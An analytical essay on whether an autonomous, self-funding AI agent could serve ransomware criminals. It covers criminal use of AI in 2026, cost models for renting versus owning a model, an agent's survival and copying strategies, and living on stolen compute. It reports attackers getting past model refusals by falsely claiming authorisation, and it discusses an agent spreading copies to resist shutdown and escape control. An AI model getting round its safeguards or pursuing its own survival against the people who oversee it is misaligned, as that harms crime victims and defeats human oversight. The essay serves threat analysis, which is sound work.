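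Users of the leaked LockBit builder gained some separation from LockBit. Securelist found that existing decryption tools could not open the files these users had encrypted, essentially because they had never shared their keys with LockBit. Anyone who obtained LockBit's key database therefore could not use it to help those victims.

A copy would also let its user avoid the companies that run commercial models. According to SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware*, those companies' reports are among the main sources of evidence about how criminals use AI in attacks. A criminal who reads them knows that the company may be monitoring his account.

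Owning a copy would not remove all the risk. The agent would still need an internet connection to do its work, and the copy would have any secret loyalty that someone had trained into the weights.

A customer who ran his own copy would also be responsible for his own security. The Argentine news site Infobae reported that researchers had found seven exposed servers belonging to affiliates of the ransomware groups INC and The Gentlemen. The servers held 8,257 AI messages from 133 sessions and information about 62 organisations. The affiliates were using commercial models, but a private copy could leave similar records on a careless user's computer.

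The customers who most needed an AI service's skills might be the least able to steal or maintain it, though AI could make both easier. According to Infobae, Kaiser says newcomers already use AI to break into other groups' remote-access tools. She suspects many of these newcomers will not last because they lack the experience and resources of established gangs.

A customer who copied the service would control the copy and pay for its computing, so it would no longer be an ownerless AI provider. Police could arrest him, and a government could offer a reward for identifying him. If he sold access to the copy, some customers might trust him more than the original AI, because he would have more to lose if they exposed him.

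### Would the agent try to stop them?

An agent that wanted steady income would have reason to prevent copying, since it could lose a customer with each copy. It could keep its weights inside a sealed processor and give customers only the results of its work. Customers could save the agent's answers and use them to train an imitation, but they would probably need a great many answers to reproduce a skilled agent.

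Doing all the work on its own machines would protect the provider's income, but it would also give the provider the fullest record of its customers' crimes. That would make customers less safe and give cautious ones another reason to want their own copy of the service.

If the agent cared mainly about survival, it might give copies away. Police would find it harder to remove 1,000 copies on customers' computers than ten on rented servers. But those customers could erase the copies' memories and rewrite their instructions, so the agent's goals might be lost even if its weights survived. The free copies would also compete for customers with the servers the agent still controlled, which would need income to keep running. Suspicious customers would also wonder why the agent was giving itself away.

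The agent could also release a basic version for free and keep its best model and its negotiation service on its own machines. Criminal sellers already do something similar with WormGPT, whose basic functions are free and whose advanced ones cost money, Computer Weekly reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Kaiser said that the free version can keep circulating if someone disrupts a paid service.

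Free versions would limit what the provider could charge, though, and by Klein and Leffler's reasoning a smaller profit would make its paid service less trustworthy. The provider could charge more if its paid version stayed well ahead of the free alternatives. That may be difficult, because open-weight models were already approaching the leading companies' models in hacking ability in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

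## Which AI tools do criminals choose now, and who controls them?

Few criminals need to steal an AI model, because they can rent a good one. Most of the attackers that investigators observed using AI in 2026 used the same coding assistants and models as ordinary programmers. They chose the targets and kept the stolen data themselves, but depended on someone else for the AI.

### From criminal chatbots to coding assistants

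WormGPT's creator shut it down in August 2023 after police and the press took an interest, according to Rapid7. FraudGPT, which appeared in mid-2023 at a few hundred dollars a month, lasted longer. Its buyers mostly wanted help with fake login pages and scam scripts, not complex malware. FraudGPT has since become a wrapper around commercial models.

Later products that took WormGPT's name were also mostly wrappers, and they were cheaper. ZeroFox reports that criminal chatbots, including WormGPT 4, cost between about $50 a month and $220 for lifetime access. If one seller charged both prices, lifetime access would cost less than five months' subscription, which would suggest that neither the seller nor the buyers expected the service to last long. Another chatbot, KawaiiGPT, is free or nearly free, and Rapid7 found little evidence that it can produce more than basic text and code.

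More expensive services promise independence from the big AI companies. Rapid7 says that some claim to run models on their own computers and that professional systems can cost thousands of dollars. The best known, Xanthorox, advertises several models working together, but Rapid7 is cautious about its claims.

Interest may now be moving away from these brands. Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026. Mentions of AI agents and related technology rose by 67%, while mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7%, as Help Net Security reports. Mentions of phishing fell by almost as much, so part of the drop may reflect less activity on the forums.

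Some criminals have turned to ordinary commercial tools. ZeroFox recounts a case from August 2025 in which a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, against at least 17 organisations and demanded between $75,000 and more than $500,000 from them. A coding assistant can run commands, which makes it more useful in an attack than a chatbot that only writes text.

### What attackers used in 2026

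The group behind Aur0ra ransomware worked through Cursor, a commercial coding assistant that offers models from several companies. Sophos found that the attackers relied almost entirely on Anthropic's models at first, then added Cursor's own model and others from xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Help Net Security, Sophos suggests that the change came when the attackers moved from building tools to breaking into networks. Price or refusals could also explain it.

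Other investigators counted Aur0ra's victims from an exposed server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that Gambit Security found AI-assisted attacks on ten victims in April and May 2026. NetNewsLedger's *Exposed Aurora ransomware server reveals AI-assisted attacks, stolen credentials and crypto laundering* (2026) reports that CloudSEK counted more than 20 compromised organisations in nine countries between April and July. Both firms apparently studied the same server, so their counts overlap.

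The clearest evidence about spending comes from seven exposed servers that SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) links to affiliates of those two groups. The affiliates spent more than $23,920 on commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Infobae. That is about $386 for each of the 62 organisations in their records. The total is about 6% of the average ransom that Coveware reported for early 2024.

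The affiliates used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and reached the models through OpenRouter, a legal service that offers models from many companies. A person wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that the affiliates' 8,257 AI messages came from one exposed directory, so the seven servers may not have recorded all of the affiliates' use of AI.

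Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports 46 encryption programs on the servers. Infobae says the affiliates had prepared them for six victims and planned to use them on 1 October, but no one has confirmed that all six attacks took place.

Another affiliate of The Gentlemen left far more to the AI. In July, researchers at Cybernews found his server, which held 3.1 terabytes of data from more than 30 companies. He typically gave an agent called Hermes the address of a company's server and a working login, and it handled most of the theft. It also wrote a report on each company and estimated how much ransom the company might pay. Hermes ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its tokens (the short pieces of text by which AI companies measure use) cost $0.40 to $4 per company, according to ETN's *AI-agentti murtautuu yritykseen neljällä dollarilla*.

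Those figures leave out servers, stolen logins and the other expenses of an attack. The affiliate also stole files without encrypting them. An agent's mistakes matter less in that kind of attack because the attacker doesn't have to provide a working decryption tool.

| Attacker | Coding tool | Models | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aur0ra's group | Cursor | Cursor's own, and models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot | Broke in, set objectives and released the ransomware |
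| INC and The Gentlemen affiliates | OpenCode | Several, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 | Wrote the prompts and approved every step |
| Another affiliate of The Gentlemen | Hermes | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Supplied the address and a login |
| A suspected affiliate of The Gentlemen | Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Directed the work during each break-in |
| A lone criminal called bandcampro | Gemini CLI | Google's Gemini | Gave instructions in Russian |

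Allan Liska of Recorded Future told Wired that AI helps more with deceptive emails and ransom negotiations than with other parts of an attack. According to Infobae's summary, he said that successful groups are still largely run by people.

### Why attackers keep the decisions and the memory

Attackers have practical reasons to supervise an AI agent. The suspected affiliate who used Claude Code attacked six organisations in late June 2026. At one of them, an Australian energy utility, Claude changed a firewall's settings, and the firewall then became unreachable. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) reports that AI-assisted work elsewhere left labels in victims' systems that could have revealed the attack.

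An affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware group wrote notes instructing his AI agent not to test stolen passwords without his permission, according to IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Exposed Server Reveals Rhysida Affiliate’s AI Use in Cyber-Attacks* reports that people kept control of targets and sensitive actions. Most of the affiliate's attempts failed, and his successes came from leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw.

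The same affiliate kept the agent's memory in ordinary files on his own server. The files recorded what he knew about each victim, what access he had and which rules applied, so a new session could continue where the last one stopped. Bandcampro's setup was even smaller, with instructions for running his network of hijacked computers in three text files totalling about five kilobytes, according to The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026).

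The Rhysida affiliate keeps the AI's memory in his own files, so he could give them to another model if an AI company closed his account. He would lose much more if the company kept the only copy on its own servers. But the memory still isn't private, because he has to send the relevant parts to the AI company whenever he uses them.

Supervising AI also takes skill. Leaked chats from The Gentlemen show that a member called zeta88 built a control panel with AI in three days but stressed that he still had to understand and correct the output, according to the intelligence firm KELA (2026). Cisco Talos found that novices could make malicious tools with AI but had limited success, while advanced users achieved far more.

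An inexperienced criminal can still make a large profit. Infobae reports that ReliaQuest researchers identified the leader of one new ransomware group as an inexperienced teenager who had collected more than $800,000 in less than two weeks. ReliaQuest's Brandon Tirado credits AI with helping newcomers start their own groups. We can infer little from one case about how many other beginners failed.

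### Open-weight models are often rented too

Criminals can run an open-weight model where no AI company monitors their requests or closes their accounts. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply, and some members remove the models' safety training. Bitsight found that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply during its study.

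KELA found that members of The Gentlemen discussed Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other Chinese models in their chats for coding and technical work. DCOD's *Ransomware The Gentlemen bouscule le marché avec un split à 90%* (2026) reports that the group used an altered version of Qwen, without its safety filters, to write software and sort through stolen documents.

Some criminals rent access to open-weight models instead of running the models themselves. The INC and The Gentlemen affiliates used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, through a commercial service. The affiliate who used DeepSeek-V4-Pro was billed for tokens, which suggests that he was renting access too. The Gentlemen's altered Qwen is the model most likely to have been under a group's own control, though the group could have run it on rented processors.

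Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel told Axios in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models required considerable expertise and computing power. The Axios article does not measure how far open-weight models trailed the leading ones in hacking ability.

Attackers' behaviour suggests how much that gap matters to them. When a model refused a request, the INC and The Gentlemen affiliates misrepresented the work as authorised and asked again, rather than switching to a more obedient model. Claude also refused the suspected affiliate using Claude Code, then complied after he falsely claimed to have permission. If a few minutes of lying can get help from a stronger model, its safety rules give an attacker little reason to accept a weaker one.

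### Discounts from people who can read everything

Criminals can buy access to commercial models from unofficial resellers for much less than the official price. One reseller, Poison Claude, charged between 5% and 15% of Anthropic's price and had 881 users, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). It obtained the access through accounts with free introductory credit.

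The identity-security company Okta, which studied Poison Claude, warned that a reseller like this can see every prompt and could leak or sell them. The reseller could also charge for a leading model and provide a cheaper one. Anthropic or the cloud companies could close the accounts without warning. A customer of Poison Claude therefore had to trust a stranger with his money and his secrets, much as a customer of an ownerless AI provider would.

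Not all 881 users were criminals, since people also buy from resellers to save money or because they cannot get an official account where they live. But the popularity of such services suggests that a large discount can outweigh worries about privacy.

A criminal who uses a stolen access key does not pay for the model at all. According to Gambit Security, an operation called Zerofot collected 2,975 working keys in seven weeks in spring 2026. The operation searched for keys to AI services, cloud computing and other online services.

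### When is it better to own a model?

A criminal who compares a rented model with one of his own has to consider more than the two prices. Owning is better when:

H/n + m + w < r + qC + dJ

The left-hand side is the monthly cost of owning. H is the price of the hardware, n is the number of months he expects to use it, and m is its monthly running cost. w is the income he loses each month if his own model is weaker than the one he could rent.

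The right-hand side is the monthly cost of renting. He pays r in rent and has a chance q each month of losing access, which would cost him C in delays and lost work. Being caught would cost him J, and owning the model would lower his monthly chance of being caught by d.

Suppose a criminal sends one billion tokens a month to a GLM model. At the official price Bitsight recorded, $1.12 per million input tokens, he pays $1,120, plus extra for the model's answers. An unofficial reseller called CloseRouter charged $0.053 per million, or $53 for the same number of tokens.

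The remaining figures are assumptions. Each month he has a 10% chance of losing his rented access, which would cost him $5,000, or $500 a month on average. Being caught would be as bad as losing $1 million. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 large processors, as in the earlier example. They cost $20,000 each, last three years and together use $1,500 of electricity a month. Renting costs $2 an hour per processor, and he needs all 13 for 100 hours a month.

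He could also buy one $2,400 graphics card, use it for two years and spend $50 a month on electricity, but it would run only a small model. Coveware puts the average ransom at $381,980. If using the weaker model meant he missed one such ransom every five years, losing his 80% share would cost him about $5,090 a month.

| Choice | Monthly cost, including lost work and income | Who else could read his prompts | Change in his monthly risk of being caught that would make it as good as the official service |
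|---|---|---|---|
| Official service | $1,620 | The model company | None |
| Unofficial reseller | $553 | The reseller and the company behind it | A rise of 0.11 percentage points |
| Rented processors | $2,600 | Perhaps the hosting company | A fall of 0.10 points |
| His own 13 processors | $8,722 | Nobody, if he secures them | A fall of 0.71 points |
| His own graphics card | $5,243 | Nobody, if he secures it | A fall of 0.36 points |

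In this example, the graphics card is by far the cheapest choice if the criminal ignores the ransom he might miss. Capability matters more than the price of the model because a single ransom is worth so much. A criminal who only writes scam emails would lose less by using a small model, so he would have a better reason to own one.

Even if the 13 processors made him no safer, they would save him money over the official service if he used more than about 7.3 billion tokens a month. Buying them might suit a group that shares one model among many affiliates. To save money over CloseRouter, he would have to use more than about 155 billion tokens a month. Criminals who are willing to use cheap resellers therefore have less financial reason to own hardware.

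The value of privacy also depends on where the criminal lives. Suppose his country's police will not arrest him, and he therefore expects to lose only $50,000 by being identified. Owning the 13 processors would have to lower his monthly risk of identification by about 14 percentage points to be worthwhile, so he would probably rent.

### Many exposures came from the attackers' own servers

Even a private model can leave records on its user's own computers. Cisco Talos notes that coding assistants log prompts on the machines that run them.

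Researchers learned about the Aur0ra, INC, The Gentlemen and Rhysida affiliates from servers that the attackers had left exposed. One of them was Azazel, the affiliate of The Gentlemen who kept ransoms from his operator. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he maintained a dedicated 29-terabyte server and a 22-terabyte archive, while most of the group's affiliates used rented or temporary storage. He had more control over his storage than they did, but he still left two servers open. The value of d in the inequality may therefore be small for careless criminals, however much they distrust AI companies.

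However, these reports draw on exposed servers, so they seldom include attackers who secure their computers. Those attackers may also be the most likely to run private models. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate both how careless criminals are and how much they depend on commercial services.

The sample is also small. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 2,830 ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026, and Halcyon counted about 111 groups claiming attacks that quarter, but the detailed cases involve perhaps half a dozen attackers. Two of them may be the same person, because Azazel and the affiliate whom Cybernews found both worked for The Gentlemen, took secrets from similar systems and used similar methods to connect an AI tool to their victims' computers.

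The forum evidence has a different bias, because people can discuss an open-weight model without using it. Bitsight's study is better evidence of growing interest in private models than of how many criminals have one.

### AI from the ransomware operator

A ransomware affiliate who does not want to find or run a model may be able to get AI from his operator. Four of the 11 new ransomware operations that Cato Networks examined in 2026 offered AI to attract affiliates, according to Infobae. These are advertising claims, and ZeroFox expects established groups to avoid such publicity, so the figure is weak evidence about the market leaders.

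At least one group seems to have shared its tools. Sophos is highly confident that Aur0ra's developers used AI to test their software against security products and then gave similar technology to associates. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who did similar work in May with about a dozen agents and a commercial coding assistant, then used the results to deploy ransomware. He may have belonged to the same group.

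This could be convenient for an affiliate, who would pay through the operator's share of the ransom and would not need an account with an AI company. An operator who served many affiliates could also spread the cost of a private model among them, and their combined use would come closer to the 7.3 billion tokens a month in the example.

The affiliate would have to give up some of the control that attackers in the 2026 cases kept. The operator could read his prompts, store the agent's memory and change its instructions. If the operator relied on a commercial account, every affiliate could lose the AI on the same day.

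## Could customers' payments keep an ownerless service running?

A ransomware operator who offers AI to his affiliates can cover its cost himself in a bad month, but an ownerless service would have nobody to make up a shortfall. It would have to cover its costs and start new copies faster than it loses old ones, which are the conditions Qu and colleagues set for Levels 2 and 3.

### What the provider would have to earn

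Qu and colleagues write the income condition as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a month. The costs on the right cover running the model (inference), outside tools, rented computers and storage, cryptocurrency transaction fees, and failed attempts.

These costs depend heavily on the model. Qu and colleagues mention that MiniMax M2.5 can run for about $1 an hour, or $730 a month, in some configurations. A provider that wanted a larger model of its own might rent a server with eight processors. At $2 an hour per processor, the rate assumed in the earlier comparison of owning and renting, the server would cost $11,680 a month.

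The table shows how many customers would cover these costs. A 20% share of Coveware's average ransom from early 2024 is about $76,400.

| What the provider pays for | Monthly cost | Subscribers needed at $50 a month | Average ransoms needed at a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at $1 an hour | $730 | 15 | One every 8.7 years |
| One eight-processor server | $11,680 | 234 | 1.8 a year |
| That server, plus $8,320 for tools, fees and failed attempts | $20,000 | 400 | 3.1 a year |
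| Three such servers, without the other costs | $35,040 | 701 | 5.5 a year |

The computing might cost less than this. According to Allen and colleagues, processors can be substantially cheaper on decentralised networks, where people rent out their own hardware, than at a comparable cloud company. They think small jobs such as running a model are likely to cost less there, but they found too little data to be sure.

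Finding 234 subscribers seems possible, since the reseller Poison Claude had 881 users. But a flat $50 fee would attract the heaviest users, because someone who sends a billion tokens a month would otherwise pay $1,120 for a GLM model at the official price. Such a customer would take up far more than their share of the server.

The provider could charge by use instead, but it would then compete with shops that resell stolen access to AI models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google found underground shops charging between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens for such access. A provider that pays for its computing would struggle to match the $0.10 price.

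Income from two ransoms a year would be much less regular than income from 234 subscriptions. Suppose the provider has just received its share of one ransom, enough to pay for the server for about six and a half months. If ransoms arrive at random, and on average just often enough to cover its costs, there is a 37% chance that none will arrive before the money runs out. If they arrive twice as often, the chance is 14%. A provider that only broke even on average would be certain to run out of money eventually, because a long enough run of bad luck would exhaust any reserve. The provider therefore needs to earn more than the minimum in Qu and colleagues' condition.

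### What it would cost to replace lost copies

Suppose a provider has three servers, each with a 10% chance of being lost in any month. It would lose about one every three months, so it would not have to replace them very quickly.

However, average loss rates may not show the risk of losing all three servers at once. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same month is 0.1%. If the servers all depend on one hosting company that might discover what they do, the chance could be as high as 10%. The provider would be safer with servers at separate companies, but each spare server would add $11,680 a month to its costs and earn nothing.

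A provider that pays for more servers also needs more customers, and any of them might inform on it. If each customer has a 1% chance of informing in a year, the invented rate used earlier, the chance that at least one does so is about 14% with 15 customers, 90% with 234 and 99.9% with 701. A provider with lower running costs needs fewer customers, so it can be more selective about whom it serves.

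### What agents with their own money have earned

The best-known experiment with self-funding agents is Spore.fun, developed by Marvin Tong of the company Phala Network. Each agent has a wallet and issues its own cryptocurrency token. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that an agent could "give birth" to two more once the value of its token reached $500,000. People who held the parent's token then voted on the characteristics and purpose of the offspring.

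That $500,000 was the latest token price multiplied by the total number of tokens, not money the agent could spend. If there are a million tokens, a single sale at 50 cents is enough to reach the threshold.

Hu and Fangting cite a study of Spore.fun in which some agents survived market pressure and others went extinct. The agents also exploited quirks of their platforms, and their descendants diverged in behavior. This is some evidence that agents can keep running on money they raise. But people who buy an agent's token usually hope to sell it for more, and they may leave as soon as the price stops rising. A criminal customer who earns money with a service has a better reason to keep paying for it.

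*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) generalises from earlier research on AI tokens to conclude that agents trying to maximise their returns speculate in tokens instead of providing productive services. This may reflect what cryptocurrency markets rewarded more than what agents can do.

There is less evidence of agents earning money from useful work. Qu and colleagues mention an AI agent whose creator said it had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would leave a small profit for an agent that costs $1 an hour, or $168 a week, but it would cover only about 7% of the weekly cost of the eight-processor server.

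Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed about 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the share is probably higher now. But an agent that completes more jobs can still lose money on them, and Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive test that measured both revenue and cost.

The criminal cases from 2026 show more progress in working without supervision than in earning money. Google reported that in the autumn it saw attackers use AI to find and exploit software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". One system, called exploit_agent, turned newly released security patches into working attacks. But its operator had set aside keys to AI models for what he called a pilot, and Google's findings, as Help Net Security describes them, include no sign that the system earned or held money.

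### Why a wallet is not enough

An agent with enough money would still depend on whoever runs its computers. Allen and colleagues distinguish intelligence autonomy, a system's ability to act on what it perceives and learns, from execution autonomy, its ability to resist tampering and shutdown. They argue that a wallet provides neither. A wallet lets an agent make payments without a person approving each one, but ordinary banking software can do that too, and an administrator can still switch off the server.

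A trusted execution environment would hide the agent's keys from that administrator but would not stop him from cutting the power. Allen and colleagues warn that he could also interrupt the agent and restore it to an earlier state, erasing everything it had learned since. Protections against this exist, but people often implement them badly. Without them, the agent might forget a customer's job even though the blockchain still showed his payment.

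### Who would pay for a rescue?

If a host shut down the service's only server and the service's wallet was nearly empty, customers could pay to restart it. But they would face a collective-action problem, because all of them would benefit from the restart and each would rather somebody else paid.

Suppose the rescue costs $50,000 and the service has 200 customers. Each earns $5,000 a month more with the AI than with the next best tool and expects the restored service to last six months. Each customer would gain $30,000, for a total of $6 million, and an equal share of the cost would be $250.

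A customer may still have good reason not to pay. If the rescue needs all 200 shares and he thinks each of the others has a 97% chance of paying, the chance that all 199 pay is only about 0.2%. His $250 would then buy him a 0.2% chance of gaining $30,000, which is worth about $70.

A smart contract could return everyone's money unless the total reached $50,000. A customer would then lose nothing if the others failed to pay, and if they all paid, his share would decide whether the rescue went ahead. But this works only if the rescue needs every share. If he thinks a few customers might pay extra, he again has a reason to wait.

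The precautions that protect customers from one another would make a rescue harder to organise. Customers who have dealt only with the AI would not know how many others there are or how to reach them. Police or a swindler could publish a false appeal for money. A payment to restart a criminal service might also give prosecutors stronger evidence against a customer than a subscription would.

The provider could announce in advance that it would serve only those who contributed to a rescue. Customers might not believe it, because a provider that had just come back online would need every subscriber it could get. The provider would do better to add a few dollars to each subscription and save the money. An extra $5 from each of 400 subscribers would raise $2,000 a month, which would cover one month's server rent after about six months.

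A large customer might pay to restart the service by itself. Suppose a ransomware group earns $60,000 a month more with the AI than without it. Over six months it would gain $360,000, so it should pay the whole $50,000 if it thinks nobody else will. The smaller customers can work this out too and will probably let the group pay. If there are two such groups, each may wait for the other, and the service could stay offline even though either could afford to restart it.

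A group that paid for the rescue would probably want control in return. Otherwise it would be financing 199 other people's use of a service that might fail again or inform on the group. With control, it could read the agent's records, limit what the agent told anyone else and charge the other customers more. If all 199 paid $1,000 a month, well below the $5,000 the service is worth to each of them, the group would collect $199,000 a month and recover the $50,000 it spent on the rescue in about eight days. Some would leave, though, because a rival criminal could now read their records.

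The amount of control a customer could buy depends on where the agent runs. Hu and Fangting say that an agent on a blockchain only freezes when it runs out of money, and that anyone can revive it by topping up its wallet. If the agent's keys are sealed inside a processor, the person who pays does not receive them, but he could still pay for one month at a time and threaten to stop. An ordinary hosting company might delete the contents of an unpaid server, and a customer would then need a surviving copy of the agent as well as money.

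Hu and Fangting compare ownerless agents to wild animals, which legally belong to whoever captures them. They expect that anyone who gives such an agent new funds and replaces its keys will become its owner. Rescuing the service this way could therefore keep it running but end its independence.

### Two services that were meant to have no owner

Two earlier non-AI projects show how services fare when no company is supposed to control them. OpenBazaar was free software that let people trade directly with each other. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that mixes users' cryptocurrency so outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals.

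Few people used OpenBazaar. Arps and Christin (*Open Market or Ghost Town?*, 2020) collected data from it for about 14 months in 2018 and 2019. They saw 6,651 participants, more than half of them for a day or less, and only about 80 were active on a typical day. Most listings appeared to be legal, but most of the sales they could measure seemed to involve illicit goods. Some criminals tried OpenBazaar, but most stayed on centralised dark-web markets, which had far more buyers. Arps and Christin suggest possible reasons for its failure, including low demand, weak privacy features and the effort of learning to use it.

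OpenBazaar also depended on supporting servers run by a company called OB1. OB1 ran short of money and stopped supporting them in early 2021. With so few regular users, the market was unlikely to attract anyone else to pay for them.

Tornado Cash attracted many more criminals, including North Korean hackers. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. Use fell but continued because nobody could switch off the main contracts. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction those contracts as property, since nobody could own or control them, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Its developers were easier to punish. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to prison in 2024, and a New York jury convicted Roman Storm on one charge in 2025.

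Thieves badly needed a way to hide the origin of stolen cryptocurrency, which Tornado Cash offered. The service also hid each user better as more people joined, including lawful users who wanted privacy. OpenBazaar also needed many users, but its competitors already had them.

Tornado Cash also has very few bills of its own. Users pay the fees for their own transactions, and thousands of people run the Ethereum network for other reasons. An AI provider could not share its costs in this way, because it would need expensive rented processors, which would be shut off if the rent went unpaid. It would be more like OpenBazaar, which needed OB1's servers.

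A government that could not switch off an agent might still cut off its money. Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the businesses that deal with the agent. For example, websites could stop listing it, and issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) could freeze its funds. An agent that kept its savings in a stablecoin might then be unable to pay its host, even if nobody had stolen its keys.

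### Could it live on stolen computing?

An agent might not need customers if it could steal what it needed to run. Besides running on hijacked AI models (known as LLMjacking), the agent that Symantec discovered was meant to install software on victims' computers to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Symantec, quoted by TechRadar, says each break-in was "capable of funding the next".

In terms of Qu and colleagues' condition, theft reduces the cost of inference almost to zero, and mining adds revenue that does not come from customers. But mining alone might not earn much. If a hijacked computer earned 10 cents a day (an invented figure), the agent would need about 3,840 of them to rent the eight-processor server.

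It is unclear whether the agent Symantec reported ever supported itself. TechRadar writes that it deployed miners, but Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that Symantec's decoy captured a mining script without running it. The script also arrived a day after the agent's instructions, from a different address. Symantec did not say how many victims the agent had, and the agent's human operators would presumably have kept any profit.

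Other cases confirm that attackers can run their tools on stolen AI. Between March and May 2026, the security research group Zenity Labs used decoys to catch three separate operators doing this. Sysdig observed another case in June and cites a count of about 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting open-weight models. Many of these servers probably run small models, which would be less useful for a difficult attack.

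Stolen access to commercial models can be worth much more. Help Net Security reports that thieves in some 2026 cases ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and that the worst cases reached $1 million. The example server could be rented for more than eight months with $100,000. But these charges are at official prices, and the thieves would earn much less by reselling the access. At Poison Claude's lowest price, 5% of the official one, $100,000 of access would sell for $5,000.

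Theft is also an unreliable source of computing power. In one case, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before the victim cancelled the stolen credentials. An agent that relied on stolen access would have to find new access faster than victims cut off the old access.

Some attackers have found a way to renew their supply of credentials. Microsoft (2026) describes an intruder who altered a company's AI software to capture new credentials whenever someone entered them. But competition for exposed models is strong. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, and most came from people or programs looking for AI access to exploit.

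An agent could also sell the computing it stole. Techzine reports that criminals were doing this in January 2026 through a marketplace called silver.inc. The agent would again need customers, but they could be people who wanted cheap AI for any purpose, and they would be easier to replace than partners in extortion.

Criminal customers would have good reason to avoid a provider that ran on stolen models. Symantec obtained the agent's complete instructions because the agent sent them to what looked like an unprotected model. A provider that worked the same way would send its customers' plans to strangers' computers, some of which might belong to investigators.

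## Under what conditions would customers and an AI provider come to depend on each other?

An agent that paid for its own computing could come to depend on its customers, and they on it, but only if both sides would lose by ending the relationship and neither could gain more by betraying the other. An agent that ran on stolen computing would have little need of customers.

### What staying is worth to a customer

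Let g be what the service earns a customer in each period beyond what he could earn with his next best tool, and let p be its price. In each period there is a chance x that dealing with the provider exposes him, which costs him L and ends the relationship. If his discount factor is δ, the value of staying is:

V = (g − p − xL) / (1 − δ(1 − x))

The numerator is the customer's average gain in one period. Dividing it by the denominator gives the value of a stream of such gains, discounted by δ, that continues only as long as nobody exposes him. If V is below zero, he does better with the next best tool.

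Suppose g is 100, p is 20, L is 1,000 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. These numbers are invented, and the unit could be any sum of money. Given the monthly discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, one period here is about five months.

If x is 5%, the customer gains 80 a period after paying for the service and expects to lose 50 through exposure. That leaves 30 a period, which makes staying worth about 308. If x is 8%, the expected loss equals the gain, so staying is worth nothing.

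If he is exposed, he loses both L and his future gains. So when x rises from 2% to 5%, his gain per period halves, but the value of staying falls by almost two-thirds, from 870 to 308.

### Leaving with a copy or a reward

The customer might do better with his own copy of the service than with his next best tool. Suppose a copy would cost 50 to get, earn him 70 a period more than the next best tool, cost 30 a period to run and carry a 2% chance of exposure. By the same formula, the copy is worth about 290, or 240 after the cost of getting it. He should stay with the provider if x is 5%, but leave if it rises above about 5.5%. If he couldn't get a copy, he would stay until x reached 8%.

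The customer should inform if the reward, multiplied by his chance of receiving it, is worth more than staying. This ignores retaliation and any leniency for his own crimes. A reward worth 200 to him would not be enough when staying is worth 308. But the same reward tempts every other customer, and if he therefore raises his estimate of x to 6%, staying is worth only 187 and he should inform.

A customer who already has a copy could inform and keep working. He would get 200 from the reward and 290 from the copy, for a total of 490, compared with 308 from staying. Informing might reveal his identity to the police, unless they paid him anonymously. Even so, the customer most likely to betray the provider may be one who no longer needs it because he has a copy.

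### What would change his mind

Better open-weight models would lower g. If g fell from 100 to 70, staying would be worth nothing with x at 5%, even if the provider had done nothing wrong.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Large Language Models Can Execute Complete Ransomware Attacks Autonomously* describes a 2025 prototype from New York University that used about $0.70 worth of a commercial model for each complete attack. Open-weight models would remove that fee, but someone would still have to pay for the hardware. The prototype does not work outside the laboratory, so the figure is weak evidence of what a successful crime would cost.

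Criminals can also build something close to the service themselves. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports on BOSSAI, an investigation in which researchers found one operator directing more than ten AI models through the chat apps WeChat and LINE. Reusable instructions let the models apply what they had learned in one campaign to the next, and several tools ran without requiring his approval. For someone like him, g is only the difference between an ownerless provider and a system he already controls.

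A leak at another provider would raise the customer's estimate of x. Suppose he believes careful providers expose a customer in 2% of periods and careless ones in 20%, and that one provider in six is careless. His estimate for a provider he knows nothing about is then 5%. If he hears about leaks and concludes that one in three is careless, his estimate rises to 8%, and he no longer gains anything by staying, even if his own provider is careful.

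### A novice, an established group and a protected one

The table applies the formula to different customers, with the price still at 20 and δ at 0.95. The values of g and L are again invented.

| Customer | g | L | Stays if x is below | Value of staying at x = 5% | Stays if x is below, after g falls by 30 |
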